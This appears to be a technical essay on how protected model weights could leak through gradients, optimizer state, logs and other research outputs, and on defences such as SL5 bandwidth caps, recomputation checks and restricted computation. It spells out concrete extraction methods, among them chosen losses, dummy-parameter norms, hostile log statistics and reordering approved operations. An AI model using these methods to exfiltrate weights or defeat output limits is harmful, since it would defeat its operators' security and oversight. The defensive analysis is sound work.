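Take a layer that multiplies its inputs X by its weights W to produce Y = XW. Training works backward from the loss, so when it reaches this layer it already has G, the gradient with respect to the outputs Y. From G it computes two more:

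```
gradient with respect to the inputs:    G Wᵀ
gradient with respect to the weights:   Xᵀ G
```

The input gradient goes back to the previous layer, where it serves as that layer's G. The optimizer uses the weight gradient to update W. A small example shows how differently the two leak:

```
W =  3  −1        token 1:  input (2, 1)   row of G (3, 1)
     2   5        token 2:  input (1, 3)   row of G (1, −1)
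```

Each input gradient is a weighted sum of W's columns, (3, 2) and (−1, 5). For token 1 it is 3 × (3, 2) + 1 × (−1, 5) = (8, 11), and for token 2 it is (3, 2) − (−1, 5) = (4, −3). A thief who knows G can recover both columns. The two gradients add up to (12, 8), which is four times the first column, and subtracting token 2's gradient from the first column gives the second.

For a larger layer, the thief can use least squares, as with an activation dump. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, the thief needs 16,384 independent rows of G. The matching input gradients take up 134 MB, the same size as the weights, and G adds another 537 MB if the thief has to record it.

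A thief who writes the graph doesn't need to record G, because the choice of loss determines it. If the loss is the layer's first output, the row of G is (1, 0) and the input gradient is (3, 2), the first column of W. Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, call this trick trivial for a single linear layer. They also cite earlier work showing that in a network with two layers and a ReLU between them, input gradients reveal the neurons' weight vectors but not their signs.

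The weight gradient doesn't contain W at all:

```
Xᵀ G  =  2  1  ×  3   1   =  7   1
         1  3     1  −1      6  −2
```

Each token adds a matrix to the gradient with respect to W, and the columns of that matrix are multiples of the token's input. The gradient therefore exposes the activations that entered the layer, as in Husain and Nguyen's experiment with photographs. W affects the gradient only indirectly, through the loss.

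The first layer's inputs represent the words of the training text, so an attacker can often recover the text from them. *FedSpy-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) did this for batches of up to 128 sequences, even when the job trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a fixed model. *MineGrad* (2026) describes a version in which the attacker first tampers with the model to make the text easier to recover. These attacks threaten the data's owner more than the model's, and the attacker normally needs to have the weights already. An operator who trains on confidential text should still guard full weight gradients as closely as the text.

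### Adding up a training log

A weight gradient from a single step reveals little about W, but a complete log of them can reveal the trained model. Under plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the gradient times a learning rate η. After T steps the weights are

W_T = W₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + g_T),

where W₀ is the starting checkpoint. If a weight starts at 0.5, the learning rate is 0.1 and the gradients are 2, −1 and 3, it ends at 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.1.

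Engineers already use this to protect training jobs against crashes. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) copied gradients from the network that connects the GPUs and sent them to separate machines, which never saw the training data or ran the model. Those machines applied the same updates to their own copy of the weights. For ResNet152, an image model with 60 million weights, the two copies matched to eight decimal places after every step.

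A gradient log for the model with 174 billion weights would take 348 GB per step, or 35 petabytes over 100,000 steps, so few thieves would choose this over copying the final weights. But under plain gradient descent, the graph could sum the gradients inside the environment and return only the sum, which takes 348 GB. An operator who blocks weights from leaving but lets gradients through would miss this.

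The thief also needs the starting checkpoint. If the job fine-tunes protected weights, the thief can learn from the log only how they changed. The danger is greater when the job starts from an open model, an older version that has leaked, or random weights whose seed the thief knows.

Most language models are trained with Adam, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, m for the gradient and v for its square:

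```
m ← 0.9 m + 0.1 g
v ← 0.999 v + 0.001 g²
w ← w − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)
```

Here m̂ and v̂ are the averages corrected for having started at zero, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With Adam, the order of the gradients matters, so their sum is no longer enough. Adam lowers a weight by about 1.27η if its first two gradients are 2 and then −1, but raises it by about 0.63η if they are −1 and then 2. The thief therefore has to replay every gradient in order, with the same settings.

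Other parts of the training recipe complicate the replay without preventing it:

- Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a typical rate of one part in 100,000, only 37% of the starting weights' direct contribution survives 100,000 steps. The thief needs the decay rate, but mistakes in the starting checkpoint also fade.
- Clipping depends on the gradient's norm, so the thief can repeat it from a complete log. If the log covers only some layers, the thief also needs the overall norm, a single number per step that engineers commonly record.
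- A missing step leaves an error. Bhardwaj and colleagues treat the copy as invalid if any gradient gets lost, because a resumed job has to match the original. A thief could probably accept a few gaps, since an ordinary gradient moves a weight by only about one learning rate in total, often around 0.0001.

Some jobs compress their gradients before using them, for instance by keeping only the largest entries. A replay then needs only the compressed gradients, which can make the log much smaller. *Optimizing Frequent Checkpointing via Low-Cost Differential for Distributed Training Systems* (Yao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes storing them in place of ordinary checkpoints. It notes that even an uncompressed gradient is a third of the size of the change it causes, since each step changes the weights and both of Adam's averages.

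### What an optimizer dump adds

An engineer investigating a spike might also ask for Adam's averages. If a weight's gradients have been tiny for thousands of steps, v is tiny too, and one large gradient then produces an unusually large step. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2026) gives the limit on that step as about 3.2 times the learning rate with the settings above.

But the file that stores the optimizer's state usually contains the weights. Large models compute with 16-bit weights, and the optimizer keeps a more precise 32-bit master copy so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) puts the master copy and the two averages at 12 bytes per weight. For the example model, that is 2.1 TB, of which the master copy takes up 696 GB. An operator who releases optimizer state has to remove the master copy first.

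The averages alone don't contain W, but a thief with the starting weights and both averages from every step could calculate each update without any gradients. Someone who sees the weights before and after a step can also solve for the gradient. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that with Adam this gives a quadratic equation with two possible answers, so choosing between them takes a little extra information.

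### Copying the hidden half of a model

The most direct experiments on stealing a model through its gradients come from split federated learning, in which several clients train one model together. Each client runs the first layers on its own data and sends the activations and the correct labels to a server. The server runs the remaining layers, which it keeps secret, and returns the gradient with respect to the activations. Because the activations are the input to the server's layers, this is an input gradient and depends on the hidden weights.

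Li and colleagues assumed that one client was a thief who knew the first layers and the architecture of the hidden ones, but never saw the model's predictions. They attacked VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier with 91.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. In the easiest setting the hidden layers stayed fixed or nearly so, and the thief could request 100,000 gradients. The last three columns show the accuracy of the stolen copy when the server hid two, five or eight layers:

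| Attack | Data the thief has | How the thief uses gradients | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | Random noise | Adjusts noise until the loss is small, then trains a copy on it | 92% | 83% | 35% |
| GAN-ME | Random noise | Trains a generator to make such inputs | 92% | 85% | 19% |
| GM-ME | Similar photographs | Trains a copy to return the same gradients | 92% | 80% | 12% |
| Train-ME | 1,000 real training photographs | Not at all | 92% | 91% | 70% |
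| SoftTrain-ME | 1,000 real training photographs | Estimates how similar the categories are | 92% | 90% | 71% |

Every attack succeeded on networks with two hidden layers, but the three attacks without real training data mostly failed on networks with eight. The paper's main figure, over 90% for five hidden layers, comes from the attacks that had real training photographs, and the better of those didn't use gradients. Using gradients without training data gave 80% to 85%, which is still enough for a usable copy.

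The gradient attacks did much worse when the server was training its layers from scratch, because the same input then produced a different gradient at each stage. With five hidden layers, the three attacks that used no training data reached 12% to 40%. *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) largely overcame this by training the copy alongside the original from the beginning. Without training data, its copy reached 81.3%, compared with 45.5% for GAN-ME in the same test.

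These results come from small image classifiers and don't show that anyone could copy a frontier language model this way. The steep decline from two hidden layers to eight suggests that copying a model with 96 hidden layers from input gradients at one point would be very hard. A gradient dump with a tap at every layer would remove that difficulty, since the thief could solve for each matrix separately.

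### Adapters are easier to steal

Most published gradient attacks on language models have targeted the training text. The closest recent result on stealing weights concerns adapters, and the attackers used activations or logits instead of gradients. Xie and colleagues examined three methods for training a company's secret adapter on a customer's private data. In all three, the customer already has the public base model and sees some intermediate results.

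From one training step on 32 sentences, the customer could fit an adapter that agreed with the secret one on 99.2% of test sentences when judging whether film reviews were positive. A model that the customer trained without any access already agreed on 90.6%. The leak made more difference on a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where agreement rose from 72.4% to 93.0%.

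The adapter had only about 131,000 weights, or 262 KB in 16-bit numbers. An output limit that makes a 348 GB model slow to steal would not protect an adapter this small, and a full log of its gradients would also be small. If an operator's valuable secret is an adapter on an open model, gradient logs deserve stricter limits than they would for the whole model. Xie and colleagues conclude that the gradients and the optimizer state must also stay hidden. Their system runs the entire training step under encryption and reveals only the finished adapter, to its owner.

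### Finding a loss spike without the gradients

A researcher can often locate the cause of a spike from summaries. For one training step of the example model, which has 576 large matrices, she could ask for any of these:

| Output | Size | What it shows about the spike | What it reveals in an honest job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full weight gradients | 348 GB | Exactly which entries grew | Activations, training text and the direction of every update |
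| Histogram of each gradient, 64 bins | 147 KB | Whether a few entries grew or nearly all | The sizes of the entries, without their positions |
| Norm of each gradient | 2,304 bytes | The layer where the large gradients began | Very little |
| Finite flag for each gradient | 72 bytes | Only infinities and NaNs | Almost nothing |

Suppose the loss jumps just after step 12,000. All the finite flags are 1, so they don't help. The norms are normally about 0.4. At step 12,000 they are still normal in layers 61 to 96 but above 90 in layers 1 to 60. Gradients travel from the last layer to the first, so she reads the list backward and starts her search at layer 60.

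The norms don't show whether bad data, a bug or a faulty chip was responsible. A histogram for layer 60 narrows this down. If a few entries are enormous, a rare token or a corrupted value is a likely cause, whereas a uniform increase points to something like a wrong scaling factor. She could also ask for the norm for each training sequence, at 4 bytes each, to see whether a single document caused the spike. Some bugs don't show up in any of these summaries. For example, reversing the sign of a gradient doesn't change its norm.

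When numbers overflow, flags that mark non-finite values are enough to locate the problem. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, had to abandon a training run of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, when its gradients became non-finite. They used diagnostic runs to look for the earliest stage that produced a non-finite value, then repeated the training with most of the calculation in 64-bit numbers.

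Politis and Pappas also tested what gradient norms reveal about the training text. They summed the norms across all positions in each document and used the total to guess whether the document contained a particular common token. Where they could separate this signal from their other attack, its strength corresponded to a score of about 0.57 to 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chance could explain part of that. The test didn't cover weights, but a norm from an ordinary training job should reveal little about them because it reduces a whole matrix to one number.

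A thief could add a dummy parameter to the graph and multiply it by a protected weight to form the loss. The gradient with respect to the dummy is then the weight itself, and its norm is the weight's absolute value. At 2,304 bytes per step, a run of 100,000 steps returns 230 MB of norms, so about 1,500 such runs could extract the whole model. The operator could round each norm to a power of two, which fits into one byte. This would cut the data the thief gets to a quarter, and a rise in the norm from 0.4 to 90 would still be obvious.

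If the summaries aren't enough, the operator can rerun the steps before the spike inside the environment. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) relies on the fact that a training run repeats the same states when its data order and random choices are fixed. An operator could save a state every few hundred steps, then rerun the job from the last one before the spike with extra checks. This takes extra computing time, but no gradients have to leave the environment.

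### Noise, clipping and restricted queries

Adding noise to gradients hinders an honest researcher more than it hinders some attackers. Politis and Pappas had an attacker reconstruct text from traffic between the two halves of GPT-2. The attacker recovered 94.2% of tokens from activations alone and 97.4% with gradients added. Noise a tenth as large as the typical gradient entry reduced recovery only to 97.3%, and noise as large as the gradient reduced it to 96.8%. When the gradients were rounded to four bits, the attacker still recovered 96.4% of tokens.

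Like coarse rounding, even the smaller amount of noise would hide the differences that TTrace checks for. But it would change a norm by only about 0.5%, so the researcher could still find the spike in layer 60. Noise might protect weights better than it protects text, but much of it would cancel out if a thief added up thousands of gradients.

Politis and Pappas also tested a harsher defence that changed the training by rounding activations and gradients to four bits, clipping the gradients and adding noise. One of their attacks on GPT-2 then did no better than guessing, but the model became useless, with a perplexity at least 60 times that of a normally trained one. Clipping also hides gradient spikes. With a limit of 1, gradient norms of 2 and 2,000 both appear as 1, so the operator should record the norm before clipping.

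In the 2023 experiments, Li and colleagues cut the number of gradient queries the attacker could make from 100,000 to 1,000. The attacks that used no training data became much weaker when the server hid many layers, but most still succeeded when it hid fewer than four. They also tried restricting how much the client's layers could learn. At the strongest setting, with five layers hidden, the accuracy of a Train-ME copy fell from 90.2% to 76.5%, but the real model's accuracy also fell, from 91.7% to 85.0%.

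An operator could instead fix the loss and the labels. The thief could then no longer choose G to pick out a column of W. GM-ME and SoftTrain-ME would also lose most of their information, because they request gradients for the same photograph under several labels. But a researcher may be testing a new loss function, and a mistake in that function could well have caused the spike. She would have to look for the mistake on a proxy model, where it may not appear.

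## The SL5 standard: capping the total volume of outputs

Rules about particular outputs, such as a fixed loss or a ban on one tap, stop only the attacks the operator has thought of. A cap on the total number of bytes leaving the protected environment also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet, because every method of copying the weights has to get enough bytes out. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues make such a cap the last line of defence.

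### A limit on the wire

The draft SL5 standard places one secure network inside another. The outer network, called the SL5 Network, has no connection to the internet, and most research and development happens there. Inside it are protected environments called Weight Enclaves, which contain every machine that trains, runs, fine-tunes or studies the protected model. Each enclave occupies a single site and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Returned tensors and debug output go from the enclave to the SL5 Network, so a thief who got the weights out of an enclave this way would still have to get them out of the SL5 Network.

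Control SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits the bandwidth of the enclave's outgoing connection. The hardware can't distinguish a returned tensor from an error message or a stolen weight, but the limit holds even if a thief has secretly taken over the computers inside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues also call for monitoring traffic and recording bandwidth use, but they rely on the hardware in case those measures fail. Larger transfers must travel on encrypted disks.

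In 2024, Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* gave a 60% chance that restricting uploads and compressing a model's answers would be a useful defence, even without strong guarantees. The security measures that Anthropic announced in May 2025 to defend against non-state attackers included limits on outgoing bandwidth.

A cap works only if the weights are much larger than the outputs people need. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls where it fails. The assumption may fail for a public chatbot, because a company can't set the cap below what its customers use. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, a 2026 blog post, puts OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, roughly the size of a frontier model's weights.

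Researchers can manage with much less. If 200 researchers each computed four truth directions daily, their results would total 13 MB a day. But full activation dumps from all 768 taps would exceed 1 TB after seven training steps. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise keeping systems that need a lot of data inside the enclave and reducing outputs before they leave, for instance by combining results or extracting only the necessary information.

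### How long it takes to steal 1 TB

The shortest possible time to steal the weights is their size divided by the daily cap. At 1 MB a day, 1 TB of weights takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. At 1 GB a day, it takes 2.7 years. If 200 researchers may each receive 1 GB a day, the total is 200 GB a day and the time falls to five days.

The five-day figure assumes that the thief can use all 200 researchers' allowances. One bribed researcher would still need 2.7 years. A thief could use all the allowances by corrupting a software library that every researcher uses, or the program that counts their bytes. The hardware measures only the traffic on the wire, so it can enforce the total cap but not individual allowances. The operator should therefore calculate the risk from the total.

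These times also assume that the thief wants every bit of the weights. Ordinary compression saves little, because the compressed model has to work well immediately. Cloudflare's *Unweight*, for example, describes making a language model 22% smaller without reducing its quality. A thief can accept much more damage from compression and repair the copy with further training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that this would let a thief shrink a model by a factor of 16 to 100. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on about 0.01% as much text as its developers had used. The resulting model scored 54.9% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5% for the original. A model with random weights scored 25.6% after the same retraining, about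 the same as guessing, so the knowledge had come from the compressed weights.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. The score of a model with 7 billion weights fell from 70.5% to 61.2% when compressed to 2.26 bits per weight, although it had much less retraining. For the most heavily compressed model, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, Brown and colleagues measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals but didn't fully test how well the model worked.

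The table shows the shortest theft times, including those for a model as small as Qwen2-1.5B and for an adapter with 131,000 weights, like the one in the gradient experiments:

| What the thief takes | Size | 1 MB a day in total | 1 GB a day in total | 200 GB a day in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 1 TB | 2,700 years | 2.7 years | 5 days |
| Model compressed 16 times | 62.5 GB | 171 years | 2 months | 7.5 hours |
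| Model compressed 100 times | 10 GB | 27 years | 10 days | 72 minutes |
| Small model | 3 GB | 8 years | 3 days | 22 minutes |
| Adapter | 262 KB | 6 hours | 23 seconds | Under a second |

A cap of 1 GB a day looks safe in the first row but not in the third. No practical cap protects the adapter. If one enclave holds models of several sizes, a cap chosen for the largest model may not protect the smallest.

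An operator can't easily make weights harder to compress. When Brown and colleagues trained a model to resist compression, the compressed size grew by only 3% to 10%. They had more success with a watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that can show where and when a thief took a copy. The watermark survived further training, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

### Why every debug byte counts

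Suppose the operator caps returned tensors at 1 GB a day but doesn't count logs, because engineers need them. A thief could then send out the whole model as log messages within a day, because a large job's raw logs already take up as much space as the model. A hardware limit prevents this only if logs have no other way out. A separate monitoring cable, a crash report to the chip maker or a faulty disk sent back for repair would bypass the limit.

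A fixed schema, like Apple's list of permitted log fields, helps the operator count how many bits the outputs can carry. Suppose an error record gives one of 1,024 operations (10 bits), one of 8 error types (3 bits) and the memory in use on a 16-step scale (4 bits). Each record carries at most 17 bits. At 1,000 records a day, sending 1 TB would take more than a million years, though 16 records could carry a 256-bit key.

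The schema limits the number of bits but not their meaning. Here are two records from a tap that reports three statistics:

```
                 minimum   mean   maximum
honest graph      −3.1     0.02     4.4
hostile graph     −1       2        3
```

The second record contains three weights from the 2-by-2 matrix in the earlier examples. They have the right format and pass a check that the mean lies between the minimum and the maximum. The operator could compute the statistics with its own software, but the graph would still determine which tensor they describe. If a tensor has only one entry, its minimum, mean and maximum all equal that entry.

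The statistics from all 768 taps take only 18 KB per step, but they add up to 1.8 GB over 100,000 steps. Six such runs could leak a 1 TB model compressed by a factor of 100. A byte count also leaves out information that isn't in the log's contents, such as the exact time a record arrives.

### Choosing the limit

Thiergart and colleagues say the cap should make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", but they give no number and list the exact thresholds among their open questions. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) compares thefts over different time scales. A theft that takes minutes is over before anyone can react, but a security team might stop one that takes days or weeks. After months or years, the model may no longer be worth stealing.

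Suppose the operator of a 1 TB model wants a theft to take at least two years, even if the thief can compress the weights 100-fold. The thief needs 10 GB, so the cap is about 14 MB a day. That gives each of 200 researchers 68 KB a day, which is very little for ordinary debugging.

The researcher's daily allowance is still enough for some investigations. To explain the overflow in layer 41, she could use the flags and statistics from all the taps for one step, one flag per token, and the suspect query and key. Together these total about 69 KB, roughly one day's allowance. The full 201 MB dump from the same tap would use up eight years of her own allowance, or 15 days of the whole group's.

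She can learn more from the same allowance by asking questions with short answers. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to find the first bad tap among 768, if each answer rules out half of the remaining taps. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar arrangement for whole models, in which the most capable model would answer only yes or no and a weaker model outside the boundary would write the full text.

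Their experiments also show that the results depend heavily on asking the right questions. They used 44 simple programming problems that Anthropic's small model Haiku had got wrong and stronger models had solved. Haiku corrected 38% of them after asking the larger model Opus ten questions, and 36% when it answered its own questions, so the answers from Opus added little. It corrected 52% when Opus wrote the questions too. Haiku often asked about things like error handling when the bug was somewhere else. Opus also had the correct solutions, which nobody has when a new job fails.

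### Rerunning a job to check its output

Another way to slow a thief is to reduce how much stolen data each output can carry. In their 2025 paper, Rinberg and colleagues considered a chatbot service whose machines a thief had taken over in order to send out weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Their defence is to recompute some of the answers:

1. A gateway keeps a secure record of every prompt and answer, along with the seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
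2. A separate trusted server picks some of the records at random.
3. It runs the same model on them with the same seeds and checks how likely an honest run would be to produce each token.
4. Security staff investigate the answers that don't fit.

Two runs without tampering can produce different outputs because rounding sometimes changes which of two tokens is chosen. This affected about 2% of tokens in the experiments. The check has to tolerate such differences, so the thief can still use them to leak some data. For a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that the thief could use less than 0.5% of the original capacity. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model from a service that sends out 1 TB a day would take more than 200 days instead of one.

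The paper gives a false-positive rate below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of results. For a million honest tokens, the first rate allows up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, which makes a big difference to the workload of the staff who investigate them.

An operator could rerun research jobs on the trusted server too. This would work against a thief who has tampered with the machines, but not against one who writes a hostile graph to return weights, because the server would run the same graph, get the same weights and approve the output. Rinberg and colleagues note that their method offers no defence when a model reveals its weights as intended behaviour.

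Tensors are also harder to check than text. If honest runs can differ in the last 4 bits of each 16-bit number, the check has to accept any values in those bits, so a quarter of the tensor's capacity could still carry leaked data. The operator could prevent this by making runs match to the last bit, as OpGuard requires, or by releasing the trusted server's output instead of the original. Rerunning every job would roughly double the computation. For a long training run, the operator could recheck a few randomly chosen steps from saved states.

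Rinberg and colleagues point out that the same system can detect bugs. If the trusted server uses different hardware and a different compiler, a mismatch means that the infrastructure is probably at fault, not the researcher's graph. A match would suggest that the problem is in her graph or her data, as it does with XLA's reference interpreter. Reporting the result to her would take one bit of output.

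### Approved operations in the wrong order

Signing each piece of code doesn't control how the pieces fit together. Suppose an enclave's chips accept four signed operations, and a hijacked host computer decides when to run them:

```
approved:  load weights → multiply by inputs → average over prompts → send out
attack:    load weights → send out
```

The second sequence uses only approved operations but sends out the weights. To prevent such composition attacks, Thiergart and colleagues suggest two remedies.

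In task-sequence attestation, the chip's firmware checks that operations run in an approved order, so it would block the second sequence. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, demonstrates this without trusting the host's main processor. But companies can't add the feature themselves, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to develop new security hardware.

The other remedy is verified fused kernels. The company merges the four steps into one signed piece of machine code, so the host no longer has separate steps to rearrange. It then verifies that the code doesn't leak weights, either alone or combined with other approved code. This approach needs no help from the chip maker but may take more engineering work.

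Both remedies suit a program that rarely changes, but debugging changes the program constantly. Each new tap requires approving a new sequence or verifying a new kernel. If approval takes a day, a search that needs three rounds of taps takes at least three days. Fusion also leaves fewer places to put a tap, as it does in XLA. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether both remedies are feasible for training, fine-tuning and research on a model's internals.

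Checking the order of operations within a job also doesn't stop a thief from combining the results of two jobs outside the enclave. Verifying kernels in combination would have to cover this case too, which is difficult because any useful result depends on the weights. The output cap doesn't prevent it either, but both results count toward the cap.

### Restricting what the code may compute

A cap works badly when the legitimate output is large. *DLBOX*, a 2025 paper by Hur, Kim and colleagues, addresses this problem for training data rather than weights. In its example, a hospital lets a startup train a model on the hospital's medical scans. The startup writes the training code and receives the finished model, which could be large enough to hold many of the scans.

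DLBox therefore restricts the computation. It releases the model only if the training code followed three rules:

- Every training example goes through the same preparation, such as cropping or flipping an image.
- Every gradient comes from a loss that the code calculates in the same way for each example.
- Only those gradients change the model, and the code has to use all of them.

The startup's code runs in a separate process and holds only references to the scans, while trusted software in a protected virtual machine carries out the operations and records what happened to each example. The rules block attempts to write scans directly into the model or to train on one patient alone. They added an average of 4% to the training time. Hur and colleagues acknowledge that DLBox can't prevent every leak, because a model always reveals something about its training data.

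It also makes debugging harder, because a developer can't look at a particular scan or see the details of an error that occurs during data processing. Hur and colleagues therefore let the data owner expose a limited number of otherwise forbidden values. An operator protecting weights could make similar exceptions, but would have to count the exposed values towards the cap.

The idea behind the three rules doesn't carry over to weights so easily. Averaging can hide one patient among thousands, but every prompt passes through the same weights. In the activation example, the inputs (2, 1) and (1, 3) gave the outputs (8, 3) and (9, 14). The average input is (1.5, 2), and multiplying it by W gives exactly the average output, (8.5, 8.5). The averages still give the thief an equation for each column of W. The advice to combine results inside the enclave is useful because it reduces the number of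 bytes, but it doesn't make each remaining byte safer.

An operator could require every job to compute the same statistics for every layer, but that would also hinder research, because researchers often need to examine one layer or a single neuron.

### What each release rule costs the researcher

Within the cap, the operator can add other rules about what leaves:

| Rule | What it does against a thief | What the researcher loses |
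|---|---|---|
| Coarser numbers | Reduces the bits in each value | Small numerical differences, such as those TTrace looks for |
| Fixed schema | Sets a maximum for each record | Evidence that nobody planned a field for |
| Budget per person | Stops one account from using the whole cap | Full dumps and repeated attempts to catch an intermittent fault |
| Human review | Catches crude copying | Time |
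| Debugging staff inside | Keeps large dumps in the enclave | Direct access to the evidence |

Coarser numbers hinder debugging least when the fault is large, like an overflow or a loss spike. They would probably hide a slow drift between two copies of the weights, so the operator should check for drift inside the secure environment and release only the verdict. A fixed schema can leave out the one field needed to find the fault, such as the top-k check in the Claude incident.

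Budgets work better if researchers can save or share them, because faults occur irregularly and someone with a difficult one may need a month's allowance in an afternoon. The operator could keep part of the cap as a shared reserve and have a second person approve each withdrawal. The total would stay the same, so the calculated time to steal the weights would too.

Human review doesn't scale to every job. If 200 researchers each submitted five graphs a day and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each graph, the work would take 167 hours a day, or more than 20 full-time reviewers. Those reviewers could still miss a composition attack. They would be more useful reviewing rare requests for large dumps, where they could also suggest a smaller output that answers the same question.

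Debugging staff inside the enclave could study a full 201 MB dump and send back one sentence, such as "the sum of squares overflows, so store it in 32 bits". This rule preserves more evidence than any of the others. But the staff wouldn't know the researcher's code as well as she does, and they might miss a pattern she would notice. They also might not be able to attach an ordinary debugger, because in the SL5 design data is readable only inside the AI chips, which block the host computer from reading it. The staff would need signed software that records taps and passes the results to a machine in the enclave.

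People who work in the secure area would also be attractive targets for bribery or extortion. Thiergart and colleagues require the highest of five clearance levels for anyone who enters the area without an escort, and they don't let anyone work there alone. They leave open whether private companies can vet people well enough for this clearance without government help.
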